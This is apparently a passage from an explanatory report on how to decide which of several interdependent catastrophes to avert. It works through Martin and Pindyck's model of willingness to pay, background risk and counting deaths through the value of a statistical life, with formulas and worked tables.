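# Deciding which of several catastrophes to avert when the value of averting each depends on the others

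## Why several large threats have to be judged together

Governments and development banks use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a public project is worth its price. Analysts estimate the project's benefits to people, subtract its costs to them, and recommend it if the result is positive. Under this method, protection against a disaster that could strike the whole world, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, is worth paying for if its benefits exceed its costs.

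The rule is sound for a single disaster but can go wrong when there are several. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (*American Economic Review*) that the value of preventing one disaster depends on which others threaten society and which of those society also prevents. Faced with five threats, each worth averting on its own, a society may do best to avert three and live with the other two, and the three need not be those with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

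### The separate test

A threat is the standing possibility of a kind of disaster, and a catastrophe is the event when it happens. Economists express both the benefit and the cost of removing a threat in terms of consumption, the goods and services that people use. (A household that earns 50,000 dollars a year and saves 10,000 consumes 40,000.)

The benefit of removing a threat is society's willingness to pay, w, which is the largest fraction of consumption it would permanently give up to remove the threat. If people would accept consuming 90 instead of 100 in every future year to be rid of pandemics, but would refuse 89, then w is about 10%. The cost, τ, is the fraction of consumption that removing the threat would permanently take. If a permanent 6% tax on consumption would cover the expense, τ is 6%.

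Under the separate test, society considers each threat on its own and averts it if its w exceeds its τ. If w is 10% and τ is 6%, for example, society should avert the threat. Martin and Pindyck accept this test when there is only one threat, but they object to applying it to several threats one at a time.

### What a lost unit of consumption is worth

An extra $1,000 a year matters much more to someone who lives on $10,000 than to someone who lives on $100,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Each additional unit of consumption adds less utility, their measure of welfare, than the one before.

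Risk aversion, written η (eta), determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. That value is proportional to 1/C^η, where C is consumption. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when η = 1, a quarter as much when η = 2 and an eighth as much when η = 3.

Utility itself is then C^(1−η)/(1−η), which for η = 2 comes to −1/C. The minus sign means nothing by itself, since only differences in utility matter. Start with consumption of 1 and halve it: utility falls from −1 to −2. Halve it again, and utility falls from −2 to −4. The second halving takes away half as many goods as the first and does twice the harm, and most of the interdependence between threats comes from this one fact. (At η = 1 the formula breaks down and economists use the logarithm of C, for which every halving does equal harm.)

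Utility functions of this family have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that people at every level of wealth react the same way to a gamble over a given percentage of what they have. Someone with η = 2 who faces an even chance of losing half her consumption would give up at most a third of it to avoid the gamble, whether she lives on ten thousand dollars or a million. With η = 1 she would give up at most 29%, and with η = 4 about 39%.

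Economists disagree about the value of η, and the disagreement matters a good deal. Martin and Pindyck assume a value above 1 and cite work in finance and macroeconomics that puts it between 2 and 5. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, report a wider range. The Stern Review of climate economics used 1, several of its critics wanted 2 to 4, an analysis of self-reported happiness gave just over 1, and research on inequality supports anything from 0.125 to 2. Economists disagree partly because a single number has to describe how people feel about risk, about gaps between rich and poor, and about gaps between the present and the future.

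### Dams and world-scale programmes

Suppose a country considers building a dam that would protect one valley and cost 0.01% of national consumption. The dam would barely change people's consumption, so it would barely change the value of an extra dollar to them. An analyst can therefore treat that value as fixed and judge the dam alone. Economists call such a project marginal. A non-marginal project is large enough to change total consumption noticeably, and with it the value of an extra dollar.

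Martin and Pindyck put the difference in terms of an approximation. Let W be welfare, and let e₁ and e₂ be the resources that society spends on two projects. For moderate amounts,

W(e₁, e₂) ≈ W(0, 0) + e₁W₁ + e₂W₂ + ½e₁²W₁₁ + ½e₂²W₂₂ + e₁e₂W₁₂

Here W₁ is the rate at which welfare changes with spending on project 1, and W₁₁ and W₁₂ show how that rate changes as society spends more on project 1 and project 2, respectively. Each term with a single e involves only one project, so the analyst could judge the projects separately if these were the only terms. The last term involves both projects, so they have to be judged together.

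For two dams at 0.01% of consumption each, the product e₁e₂ is one ten-thousandth the size of e₁ and can be ignored. But the product is a fifth the size of e₁ for two programmes at 20% each, so the value of one programme depends noticeably on whether society carries out the other.

Size here means size relative to the economy that pays and benefits. Dietz and Hepburn's example of a non-marginal project is Nam Theun II, a dam in Laos whose construction costs came to around 10% of the country's consumption. They find that for some values of η between 3 and 3.75, the usual method gets the sign of the project's net benefit wrong. In their example of a smaller error, with η = 1, a one-off gain of 10% of consumption adds about 5% less welfare than an analyst would report by valuing every unit at the rate that applied before the gain.

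Many small projects can raise the same difficulty as one large one. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), an earlier version of the 2015 article, shows this with a large number of independent threats, each with the same benefit and cost of averting it. Under the separate test, society should avert either all of them or none. But averting all of them would bring consumption almost to zero. If each costs 2% of consumption, removing a hundred threats leaves people with 13% of what they had, and removing two hundred leaves them with less than 2%. Society should stop at some point before averting them all, but the separate test provides no stopping point.

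### Two catastrophes, worked through

Martin and Pindyck's smallest example has two dates, today and a later time T. Consumption is 1 today and would also be 1 at T, but two catastrophes are certain to strike by then unless society averts them, and each halves consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up a fraction of its consumption at both dates. Risk aversion is η = 2, and welfare at T counts as much as welfare today, so total welfare is −(1/C today + 1/C at T).

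Suppose first that only one threat exists. If society does nothing, consumption is 1 at the first date and ½ at the second, and welfare is −(1 + 2) = −3. If it gives up a fraction w of consumption to remove the threat, consumption is 1 − w at both dates and welfare is −2/(1 − w). The two welfare levels are equal when w is one third, so society would give up as much as a third of its consumption to remove the threat.

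If both threats exist and society does nothing, consumption at T is a quarter and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. If society gives up a fraction w of consumption to remove one threat, welfare is −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. Averting a catastrophe is now more valuable, even though it would do the same proportional damage as before, because people expect to be poorer at T and will feel the loss more. Removing both threats gives welfare of −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60%.

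Society would therefore pay 40% to remove the first threat and then a third of the remaining 60%, or another 20%, to remove the second. The total is 60%, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures of 40%.

Finally, let each removal cost 35% of consumption. Since 40% exceeds 35%, both threats pass the separate test. Here is what happens to welfare.

| Society averts | Consumption today | Consumption at T | Welfare |
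|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting only one of the two threats is best, and averting both is better than averting neither. Because the threats are identical, it makes no difference which one society averts.

The separate test gives the wrong answer only when costs are between 33% and 40%, a fairly narrow range. Below 33% society should avert both threats, and above 40% it should avert neither. The loss from following the test is also much smaller than the loss from doing nothing. In this example, at least, the interdependence means the usual rule needs correcting, but it doesn't justify abandoning protection.

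### What raises the value and what lowers it

Two effects in the example are easy to confuse, one from the threats that remain and one from the money society has already spent. To separate them, we can set initial consumption at 100 and ask how many units society would give up at each date to remove threat B.

While threat A remains, the answer is 40. If threat A disappeared at no cost, the answer would be 33. If society had paid 35 to remove threat A, it would have 65 left, and the answer would be about 22. The drop from 40 to 33 comes from removing background risk, the economists' term for the other threats that remain while one is being valued, and the further drop to 22 comes from having paid.

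Background risk has two opposing effects on the value of averting a catastrophe. If threat A is going to halve consumption anyway, catastrophe B destroys fewer goods, which makes it less worth averting, but each of those goods matters more because people have less. According to *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, a set of lecture slides by Martin and Pindyck (2017), the second effect is larger when η is above 1, so the remaining threat raises the value of averting B. When η is below 1, the threat lowers that value. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, so in the two-date example society would pay 29% to remove B whether or not A was there.

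The effect of having already paid for A depends on how the cost of the second programme is set. Martin and Pindyck assume that removing a threat takes a fixed share of whatever consumption is left. After society has paid for A, removing B costs 35% of the remaining 65 units, or about 23 units, and brings a benefit of about 22. Paying for A reduces the cost and benefit of removing B in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect whether the second programme is worthwhile. The second programme fails because the first threat has gone, which lowers the value of removing B from 40% to 33% of what is left. Martin and Pindyck's verbal explanation relies on the payment, arguing that a large sacrifice makes any further sacrifice hurt more. That is true, but under their assumption it also makes further protection more valuable by the same factor.

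Cost does matter if the second programme takes a fixed amount of goods. Suppose removing B takes 35 units no matter how poor society has become. Averting both threats then leaves 30 units at each date, and welfare is −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing. Martin and Pindyck mention costs of this kind in a footnote and call their own assumption conservative, which is fair because it makes groups of programmes cheaper.

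### Where the idea came from

The warning about large projects is about as old as modern project appraisal. In a 1972 manual, Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin acknowledged that their usual rule assumed a project's net benefits were small compared with total consumption, and wondered whether using it for larger projects would lead to serious errors. In their 1974 textbook, Ian Little and James Mirrlees made the related point that planners have to know where the economy should be heading before they can decide how to begin. Neither group took the matter far. According to Dietz and Hepburn, the 1972 manual includes one rough calculation, with a single utility function and a one-off benefit.

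Background risk has been studied separately, in the theory of how people choose among gambles. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) examined how someone who already faces a risk she cannot expect to gain from responds to a second, independent risk. They identified the utility functions for which the first risk makes her more cautious about the second, and named this property risk vulnerability. The threats in Martin and Pindyck's example are a harsher background risk, since they can only reduce consumption.

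Dietz and Hepburn brought the first of these lines of work to climate policy. Using DICE, a computer model that links the world economy to the climate, they valued a programme to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With η = 0.5, the usual method, which is meant for marginal projects, undervalued the programme by 25 trillion dollars, roughly 30% of its true value. With η = 1, on two of the three growth paths they tried, it showed a net loss where there was a small net gain, though they warn against trusting the sign of so small a figure from such a model. They also note that 62 of the 103 estimates in a well-known survey of the damage from carbon emissions had used this method.

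All of this work dealt with how to value one large project, or how one risk affects another. In 2015, Martin and Pindyck examined how to choose among many large projects at once, a question that to their knowledge nobody had addressed before.

### The order of the decision

To choose well, a society first estimates what it would give up to remove each threat while all the others remain. Martin and Pindyck do this with a model in which catastrophes arrive at random and can recur. Some catastrophes mainly kill people and barely change the survivors' consumption, so the estimate has to put a value on deaths too. Once society also knows what removing each threat would cost, it can compare sets of threats using a rule that adds the benefits in a set and multiplies the costs.

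That comparison takes more work than testing each threat separately, so one can first check whether the separate tests would pick the same threats. Actual policies complicate the choice further, since many only make a catastrophe less likely and some reduce several threats at once. The report covers threats that could end humanity last, because the measure of benefit used for the others assumes that people survive and consume less.

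## Measuring what it is worth to avert each threat

In the two-date example, both catastrophes were certain to strike by a known time. Real threats strike at unpredictable times and can strike more than once. Martin and Pindyck's full model allows for this and calculates w for each threat from five numbers. Two are how often the threat strikes and how much it destroys. The other three are how fast the society's consumption grows, how much the society discounts the future, and how averse it is to risk.

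Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven threats: a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms, earthquakes and a "mega-virus" (a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu). This section uses the mega-virus to show the method, and a later section covers where their inputs come from.

### How catastrophes arrive

The arrival rate, λ, is the expected number of catastrophes of one kind per year. With λ = 0.02, a catastrophe strikes once every fifty years on average. Martin and Pindyck assume that the chance is the same every year, whatever has happened before (a Poisson process), so a pandemic is as likely the year after a pandemic as it is after fifty years without one.

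Forecasters more often give the probability p of at least one catastrophe over T years, in which case λ = −ln(1 − p)/T. A 50% chance over ten years gives a λ of about 0.07, and an 18% chance over the same period gives about 0.02.

Each catastrophe multiplies consumption by a random fraction z, the share that remains. The loss is permanent: consumption goes on growing at its old rate g, but from the lower level. If consumption starts at 1, then after t years it is

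C = e^(gt) × z₁ × z₂ × z₃ × …

with one z for each catastrophe so far. Two catastrophes that leave 90% and 80% of consumption put a society at 72% of where it would have been, for ever.

The model uses the whole range of possible losses, not only the average. Martin and Pindyck use a power law, which modellers often use for floods and hurricanes. Under it, the chance that a catastrophe leaves less than a fraction x of consumption is x^β, so a higher β means milder catastrophes. The average loss is 1/(β + 1), so β is 4 if the average loss is 20%. For the mega-virus, β is 5 and the average loss is one sixth of consumption, but about 17% of mega-viruses would take more than 30% of consumption, and 3% would take more than half.

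These assumptions suit some threats better than others. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that a climate catastrophe might happen only once, and that its arrival rate probably rises over time. They treat it like the other threats because constant rates make w the same in every year, which keeps the later comparison manageable.

### From the risks to welfare

The remaining inputs are the growth rate g, η, and the rate of time preference δ, at which society discounts future welfare simply because it comes later. Martin and Pindyck set both g and δ at 2% a year. They regard δ and η as choices for policymakers, with no single correct value. Work in macroeconomics and finance suggests a δ of 2 to 5%, while some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue that it should be zero on ethical grounds.

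The calculation is easiest to follow with η = 2, where utility is −1/C and society wants to keep 1/C low. Growth lowers 1/C by 2% a year, and discounting reduces its weight by another 2% a year. Catastrophes raise 1/C. A mega-virus multiplies it by 1/z, which averages 1.25 when β = 5, an average increase of 25%. At 0.02 mega-viruses a year, that adds 0.5% a year. The other six threats together add 0.86% a year.

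The discounted expected value of 1/C therefore shrinks by 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.86 = 2.64% a year. It starts at 1, so its total over all time is 1/0.0264, or 37.8, and welfare is −37.8.

For any η above 1 the steps are the same, with C^(1−η) in place of 1/C. Let κ(1−η) be the yearly growth rate of the expected value of C^(1−η). Then

κ(1−η) = −g(η − 1) + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N

Each a is one threat's contribution: its arrival rate times the average proportional rise in C^(1−η) when it strikes. Under the power law,

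a = λ(η − 1)/(β − η + 1)

and welfare is

W = 1/(1 − η) × 1/(δ − κ(1−η))

Everything that follows uses D = δ − κ(1−η), the rate at which discounted expected harm shrinks. Every threat makes D smaller. In the example, D is 0.0264.

### The value of removing one threat

Removing a threat sets its λ to zero, which takes its a out of κ and raises D by the same amount. Giving up a fraction w of consumption for ever multiplies welfare by (1 − w)^(1−η). When w is society's willingness to pay, the two changes cancel:

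(1 − w)^(1−η)/(D + a) = 1/D

Solving for w gives

w = 1 − [D/(D + a)]^(1/(η−1))

The utility benefit B is w restated in units of welfare, B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1. Substituting the line above leaves something very simple:

B = a/D = [λ(η − 1)/(β − η + 1)] / [δ − κ(1−η)]

For the mega-virus at η = 2, a is 0.02 × 1/4 = 0.005. D is 0.04 minus the seven threats' combined contribution of 0.01356, which leaves 0.02644. B is 0.005/0.02644 = 0.189, and w is 1 − 1/1.189 = 15.9%. Removing the mega-virus cuts the total harm from 37.8 to 31.8, and society could then lose 15.9% of its consumption every year before the total returned to 37.8.

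If the mega-virus were the only threat, D would be 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035, B would be 0.143 and w would be 12.5%. Background risk accounts for the gap between 12.5% and 15.9%, and the gap widens quickly as η rises.

| Mega-virus | D | B | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2, no other threats | 0.0350 | 0.143 | 12.5% |
| η = 2, six other threats | 0.0264 | 0.189 | 15.9% |
| η = 4, no other threats | 0.0500 | 0.600 | 14.5% |
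| η = 4, six other threats | 0.0148 | 2.030 | 30.9% |

The values of w with six other threats come from Martin and Pindyck. The values for the mega-virus alone were calculated for this report from their inputs, using the single-threat formula in the 2014 version of their paper. At η = 4, an analyst who ignored the other threats would report less than half the correct value.

The other inputs matter just as much. With η = 2 and all seven threats present, lowering δ from 2% to zero raises w for the mega-virus from 15.9% to about 44%, and raising δ to 5% lowers it to about 8%. If every mega-virus reduced consumption by exactly one sixth, w would be 12.7% instead of 15.9%, so about a fifth of the value of averting the mega-virus comes from uncertainty about how bad it would be. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a later paper by Martin and Pindyck that concentrates on deaths, puts the willingness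 to pay to avoid major pandemics at 10% or more of annual consumption.

### Why the B's add and the w's do not

Society will usually want to know what it is worth to remove several threats together. The formula B = a/D makes this easy.

Removing threat 1 raises D by a₁, so B₁ = a₁/D. Removing threat 2 instead raises D by a₂, so B₂ = a₂/D. Removing both raises D by a₁ + a₂, because the threats strike independently and each contributes its own separate term to κ. The benefit of removing both is therefore (a₁ + a₂)/D, which is B₁ + B₂. The same argument works for any number of threats. Martin and Pindyck call this Result 1 and write it in terms of w. For any set S of threats,

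(1 − w_S)^(1−η) − 1 = the sum, over the threats in S, of (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

As in the two-date example, the w's do not add. This is because each further unit given up hurts more, so B rises faster than w. At η = 2, a w of 10% corresponds to a B of 0.11, a w of 20% to 0.25 and a w of 50% to 1. Two threats with w's of 10% each have a combined B of 0.22, which corresponds to a w of 18%.

Adding up separate studies of the seven threats would greatly overstate the value of averting them all. At η = 2 the separate w's sum to 46.3% of consumption, but society would give up only 33.9% to avert all seven. At η = 4 they sum to about 91%, which would leave people with about a tenth of their consumption, but the true figure is 44.2%.

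Whether the values of B add up exactly depends on how catastrophes arrive in the model. In the two-date example, each threat had a w of 40%, or a B of 0.67, while the pair had a w of 60%, or a B of 1.5, which is more than the two separate B values combined. The catastrophes in that example were certain and struck once, so averting one did not simply subtract a fixed amount from a yearly rate. Result 1 holds only approximately for threats that can happen only once or that become more likely with time.

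### When welfare is infinite

The formulas hold only if D is positive, meaning that growth and discounting together outweigh the catastrophes. Otherwise, discounted expected harm grows from year to year, so its sum has no limit and welfare is minus infinity. As D approaches zero, w approaches 100% for every threat, however small.

The power law also requires β to exceed η − 1 for every threat. Otherwise, the rare catastrophes that leave almost no consumption do so much harm that the average harm of a single catastrophe is infinite. This condition rules out threats with an average loss of at least half of consumption when η = 2, and at least a quarter when η = 4.

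In practice the condition on D binds first. Martin and Pindyck's 2014 version gives limits for a society facing one threat, with η = 2 and g and δ at 2%. A catastrophe that takes 25% of consumption on average can strike no more than once every 12 years, and one that takes 40% no more than once every 50 years. A catastrophe that strikes every 25 years can take at most a third of consumption on average, or at most a quarter if δ is zero. With several threats the limits are tighter, because all the threats draw on the same D.

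Martin and Pindyck's own example is close to the point where welfare becomes infinite. At η = 4, growth and discounting add 0.08 to D and the seven threats subtract 0.065. The example assumes that a climate catastrophe would reduce consumption by 20% on average, the middle of a range of estimates from 10% to 30%. If the average were 22%, w for climate would rise from 18% to about 44%, and w for the mega-virus would rise from 31% to about 48%, even with the same assumptions about viruses. Welfare would become infinite if the average reached about 22.5%.

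A very high w can therefore mean either that the threat is terrible or that the model is close to breaking down. An analyst can tell which by reporting D alongside the w's and varying each β slightly. If small changes in one threat's losses greatly change the value of averting all the others, the w's are not yet reliable enough for choosing between programmes.

### Keeping the background the same

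Different teams usually study different threats, and each is likely to make its own assumption about the other threats. Suppose one team values averting nuclear terrorism as if it were the only threat, and another values flood protection with all seven threats present. At η = 2 and with Martin and Pindyck's inputs, the first team reports 6.3% and the second 6.1%, so the two seem about equally valuable. If both teams assume all seven threats are present, the figures are 8.6% and 6.1%.

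The first team's figure can still be of use. An analyst can convert it into a B, which is 0.067, and then recover the threat's own contribution from

a = [δ + g(η − 1)] × B/(1 + B)

which gives 0.0025. Once every threat has its a, the analyst sums them, finds D and recalculates all the B's as a/D. This works only if all the teams used the same g, δ and η, or if their λ's and β's are available so that the analyst can start again.

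A subtler form of the same mistake is to update some of the figures halfway through a decision and mix them with the old ones. If society removes the mega-virus, w for nuclear terrorism falls from 8.6% to 7.4%, because the background is safer. The rule for choosing among sets of threats already accounts for this change, and it requires every B to be calculated from the starting position, with all the threats present.

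The background also includes threats that nobody proposes to avert, so ordinary booms and slumps and unavoidable disasters belong in κ. Martin and Pindyck note that their formulas can include these without any other change. However, their numerical example omits nuclear war, asteroids and several other dangers, along with the conventional wars and depressions that caused most of the economic damage of the last century.

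### How large the background is

Two independent lines of work help to judge how much risk such a list might miss. In *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, Barro (2013) counted 185 occasions since 1870 when output per person in one of 40 countries fell by 10% or more over a short period. Countries entered such a disaster in about 4% of years and lost 21% of output per person on average. Wars and depressions caused most of these disasters, and none had an environmental cause.

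In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2009) inferred the risk from financial markets. They assumed, as in the model above, that shocks arrive at random and that the fraction of the capital stock each one destroys follows a power law. They then estimated the λ and β that would produce the fluctuations in American share prices between 1947 and 2008. Their estimates imply a shock every 1.4 years on average, with an average loss of 4%. Most of these shocks are part of ordinary economic life, but the same distribution implies a 1.7% chance each year of losing 15% or more, and a 57% chance of at least one such loss over fifty years.

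Under the power-law formula, Martin and Pindyck's seven threats imply a 1.4% yearly chance of a loss of 15% or more, which is close to the market-based figure. For losses of 10% or more, the estimates range more widely, from 2.2% a year for the seven threats to 4% from Barro's historical data and 6.2% from Pindyck and Wang.

Neither benchmark is reliable enough to settle the matter. Barro's disasters struck individual countries, and a global threat differs from a war that ruins one country. Pindyck and Wang's data contain no catastrophes, so their figure for large losses extrapolates a pattern in monthly share prices well beyond the sample. Their average for losses above 10% is somewhat reassuring, because at 13.7% it nearly matches the 13 to 14% that Barro and Tao Jin estimated directly from past contractions.

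Still, the possible effect on w is large. Suppose we add Barro's disasters to the seven threats, occurring at a rate of 4% a year and causing a loss of exactly 21% each time. At η = 2, w for the mega-virus rises from 15.9% to about 24%. At η = 4, D turns negative and the model gives no value for w. Barro's list includes some losses from the 1918 flu, so there is a little double counting, but not enough to change the conclusion.

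Pindyck and Wang calculate that insurance against losses of 15% or more would cost over 7% of consumption a year. About half of that covers the expected loss, and the rest pays for bearing the risk. Because insurance compensates for a catastrophe but doesn't prevent it, this figure is related to w but is not a direct estimate of it.

Barro comes closer. He assumes that environmental disasters have a 1% chance of occurring each year and cause the same range of losses as the historical ones, and that society can lower the chance by spending on prevention. If each 1% of GDP cuts the remaining chance by about 63%, society should spend 2.5% of GDP. The chance would fall to 0.08%, and people would be willing to give up a further 8% of GDP to have this option. In total, they would be willing to pay about 10% of GDP to remove most of one threat, which is the same order of magnitude as Martin and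 Pindyck's results.

Barro says he cannot judge how effective prevention is, and the historical record does not establish the 1% annual chance of an environmental disaster either. Even if we treat all the countries as one, 142 years without such a disaster would happen about a quarter of the time at that rate. The results are sensitive to the rate. If each 1% of GDP spent on prevention cuts the chance by about 18%, the best level of spending is 4.2% of GDP when the initial chance is 1% a year, but 0.7% when it is 0.5%.

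### Whether background risk raises or lowers the value

Barro disagrees with Martin and Pindyck about how a greater risk of other disasters affects the amount worth spending to avert an environmental one. When he raises the yearly chance of other disasters from 3% to 4% and leaves the environmental threat unchanged, the best level of environmental spending falls from 4.2% of GDP to 3.9%. Martin and Pindyck's model would give the opposite result at Barro's level of risk aversion, 3.3, because it is above 1.

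The disagreement arises because Martin and Pindyck use η to measure both dislike of risk and dislike of gaps in consumption between dates. Barro uses a utility function, developed by Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil, that gives each its own number. He sets dislike of risk at 3.3 and dislike of gaps at 0.5. In his equations, a more dangerous future has the same effect as greater impatience when dislike of gaps is below 1, so society spends a little less on protecting that future, but it spends more when dislike of gaps is above 1. Martin and Pindyck get the higher spending because their single η is above 1.

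Barro chooses 0.5 partly because a value above 1 oddly implies that share prices rise relative to dividends when disasters become more likely. Pindyck and Wang also use a value below 1 in their main calculation, about 0.67, but they report that other economists' estimates imply values from 0.5 to far above 1. An analyst who leaves out other threats will slightly overstate the value of averting the one under study if Barro's value is right, and will understate it, perhaps by half, if Martin and Pindyck's is right.

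## Counting deaths as well as lost consumption

The model so far measures a catastrophe by the consumption it destroys. To compare a pandemic, which does most of its harm by killing people, with a flood or a financial crisis, an analyst needs to know how much lost consumption is equivalent to a death.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) took that rate from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. Pindyck and Martin refined the method in later drafts, and the *Economic Journal* published the final version in 2021.

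### A sum over the living and the dead

Let N be the number of people alive at some date, and N* the number who would have been alive if no catastrophe had ever killed anyone. Martin and Pindyck define welfare as the expected value of

∫ e^(−δt) × [N × u(C) + (N* − N) × v(C)] dt

where u(C) is the utility of a living person and v(C) is the utility assigned to a dead one. An economic disaster lowers C for everyone. A pandemic lowers N and, by assumption, leaves the survivors' consumption alone. The difficulty is choosing v.

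Two obvious ways to assign utility to the dead fail when η is above 1. If the dead have zero consumption, their utility is minus infinity, and a single death outweighs any other loss. If they have zero utility, death looks like a gain, because the utility of the living is negative. With η = 2 and consumption of 1, dying would raise a person's utility from −1 to 0.

Economists usually get round this by adding a constant to utility. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, set utility after death at zero and give the living

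u(C) = b + C^(1−η)/(1−η)

with b large enough to make the total positive. In most economic problems such a constant makes no difference, but here it determines how much consumption a year of life is worth. With η = 2 and b = 8, a year of life is worth 7 times annual consumption when C is 1, and 15 times when C is 2. This is how Hall and Jones explain the growing share of American spending that goes to health care. As people get richer, more consumption adds little to their welfare and more years add a lot.

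### From the price of safety to the utility of the dead

Martin and Pindyck do without the constant by inferring the value of preventing a death from what people pay for safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $900 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $9 million.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from decisions such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. The estimates that Martin and Pindyck survey run from 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. The US Environmental Protection Agency's figure, $9.7 million in 2017 dollars, is about 6 times the lifetime consumption of an average American. Estimates from soldiers' re-enlistment decisions are only $3 to $4 million.

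Now let X be a person's wealth, which in this model is proportional to consumption, and let p be her chance of dying. Her expected utility is

(1 − p) × u(X) + p × v(X)

Cutting p by a small amount dp raises this by (u − v)dp. Paying dX for the cut lowers it by [(1 − p)u′ + pv′]dX, where u′ and v′ are the utility of an extra dollar to the living and the dead. The VSL is the ratio dX/dp at which the two effects balance:

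VSL = (u − v) / [(1 − p)u′ + pv′]

People's chance of dying is normally low, so Martin and Pindyck set p to zero, which leaves VSL = (u − v)/u′. If the VSL is s times wealth, then

v(X) = u(X) − s × X × u′(X)

With the usual utility function, X × u′(X) is simply X^(1−η), and so

v(X) = [1 + s(η − 1)] × X^(1−η)/(1−η)

Death therefore multiplies a person's (negative) utility by 1 + s(η − 1). With η = 2 and s = 7, it takes her from −1 to −8, the same as if her consumption fell to an eighth of its old level. In general the equivalent fraction is

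ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

which is about 0.26 at η = 3 and 0.36 at η = 4. (Martin and Pindyck print 0.27 and 0.42, but these don't follow from their formula.)

The −8 sets the gap between the utilities of life and death so that people in the model pay as much for safety as real people do. It doesn't describe being dead, because adding a constant to both utilities would leave the gap unchanged.

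Hall and Jones's method gives the same gap at the starting level of consumption if b matches the VSL. The two methods diverge as people get richer, because the VSL rises in proportion to income under Martin and Pindyck's method and faster than income under Hall and Jones's. The estimates Martin and Pindyck cite suggest that a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by only 0.5 to 0.6%, so neither method fits the evidence well.

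### The factor of five

If a catastrophe kills a fraction φ of people, the equivalent fall in everyone's consumption is

1 − [1 + s(η − 1)φ]^(1/(1−η))

Martin and Pindyck used a simpler conversion in their 2015 article. They took a VSL of six times lifetime consumption and treated losing a fraction of lives as at least as bad as losing five times that fraction of consumption. A pandemic that kills 3.5% of people then counts as a loss of 17.5% of consumption, close to the average loss of one sixth that they assume for the mega-virus. With s = 6, the later formula gives 17.4% at η = 2 and 15.0% at η = 4 for the same pandemic.

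As more people die, the equivalent fall in consumption rises less than proportionally. With s = 7 and η = 4, killing 10% of people is equivalent to a 31% fall in consumption, but killing 80% is equivalent to only a 62% fall. The formula is unsuitable for extinction because it would make everyone dying no worse than everyone living on 36% of their former consumption.

A less obvious problem with the 2015 conversion is that it makes extreme pandemics much more common than a power law for deaths would. It applies the factor of five to the average pandemic, and the power law then spreads the converted losses so widely that 3% of mega-viruses eliminate more than half of everyone's consumption. At η = 4 and s = 6, halving everyone's consumption does as much harm as killing 39% of people. If deaths themselves followed a power law with an average of 3.5%, only about one pandemic in a million would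 be that deadly.

Counting the deaths directly, with the other six threats unchanged, lowers w for the mega-virus moderately at η = 2, from 15.9% to 11.6%, and much more at η = 4, from 30.9% to 7.8%. When its deaths are converted to lost consumption, the mega-virus also accounts for nearly half of what the seven threats subtract from D at η = 4, so the conversion is a large part of why that example comes so close to infinite welfare.

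### Pandemics alongside economic disasters

In the 2021 article, Martin and Pindyck count deaths directly and compare pandemics with one other threat, sharp economic contractions. They use two sets of inputs, both with η = 3, s = 7, δ = 5%, consumption growth of 2% and population growth (n) of 1%.

The low-risk set has one pandemic every 50 years on average. The high-risk set doubles that rate because epidemiologists have warned that pandemics are becoming more likely. For contractions, Martin and Pindyck use Robert Barro and José Ursúa's records of GDP since 1870. The low-risk set uses world data, and the high-risk set uses American data, which imply smaller but much more frequent shocks.

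The values of w below come from putting these inputs into Martin and Pindyck's formulas. They are within about a percentage point of the rounded figures in their text.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between pandemics | 50 years | 25 years |
| Average share of people killed | 4% | 4% |
| Average time between contractions | 13 years | 3.4 years |
| Average loss of consumption | 12% | 5% |
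| w for pandemics | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| w for pandemics if there were no contractions | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| w for contractions | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| w for contractions if there were no pandemics | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| w for both together | 28.6% | 38.3% |

The 9.5% is calculated from the rate δ − n + g(η − 1), which is 0.08. Contractions reduce this rate to about 0.050, which replaces the D used earlier. Pandemics kill an average of 0.08% of people a year, and each death counts for s(η − 1) = 14. The utility benefit B of removing pandemics is then 14 × 0.0008/0.0506 = 0.221, which corresponds to a w of 9.5%. The denominator includes a small correction for people whom earlier pandemics have already killed.

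About a third of the value of averting pandemics comes from the presence of contractions. Pandemics have a smaller effect on the value of averting contractions, accounting for 11% of it in the low-risk case and 18% in the high-risk case. The effect of contractions is probably overstated, because the model makes every economic loss permanent, whereas research that Martin and Pindyck cite found that countries recover about half of the lost output on average.

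When deaths are counted, the rule that the B's add also no longer holds exactly. In the low-risk case the separate B's sum to 0.944, but the B for removing both threats is 0.961. Martin and Pindyck therefore compare the welfare from each policy directly. Adding the B's would cause only a small error, however, giving a w for both threats of 28.3% instead of 28.6% in the low-risk case and 37.3% instead of 38.3% in the high-risk case.

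### How deadly pandemics are

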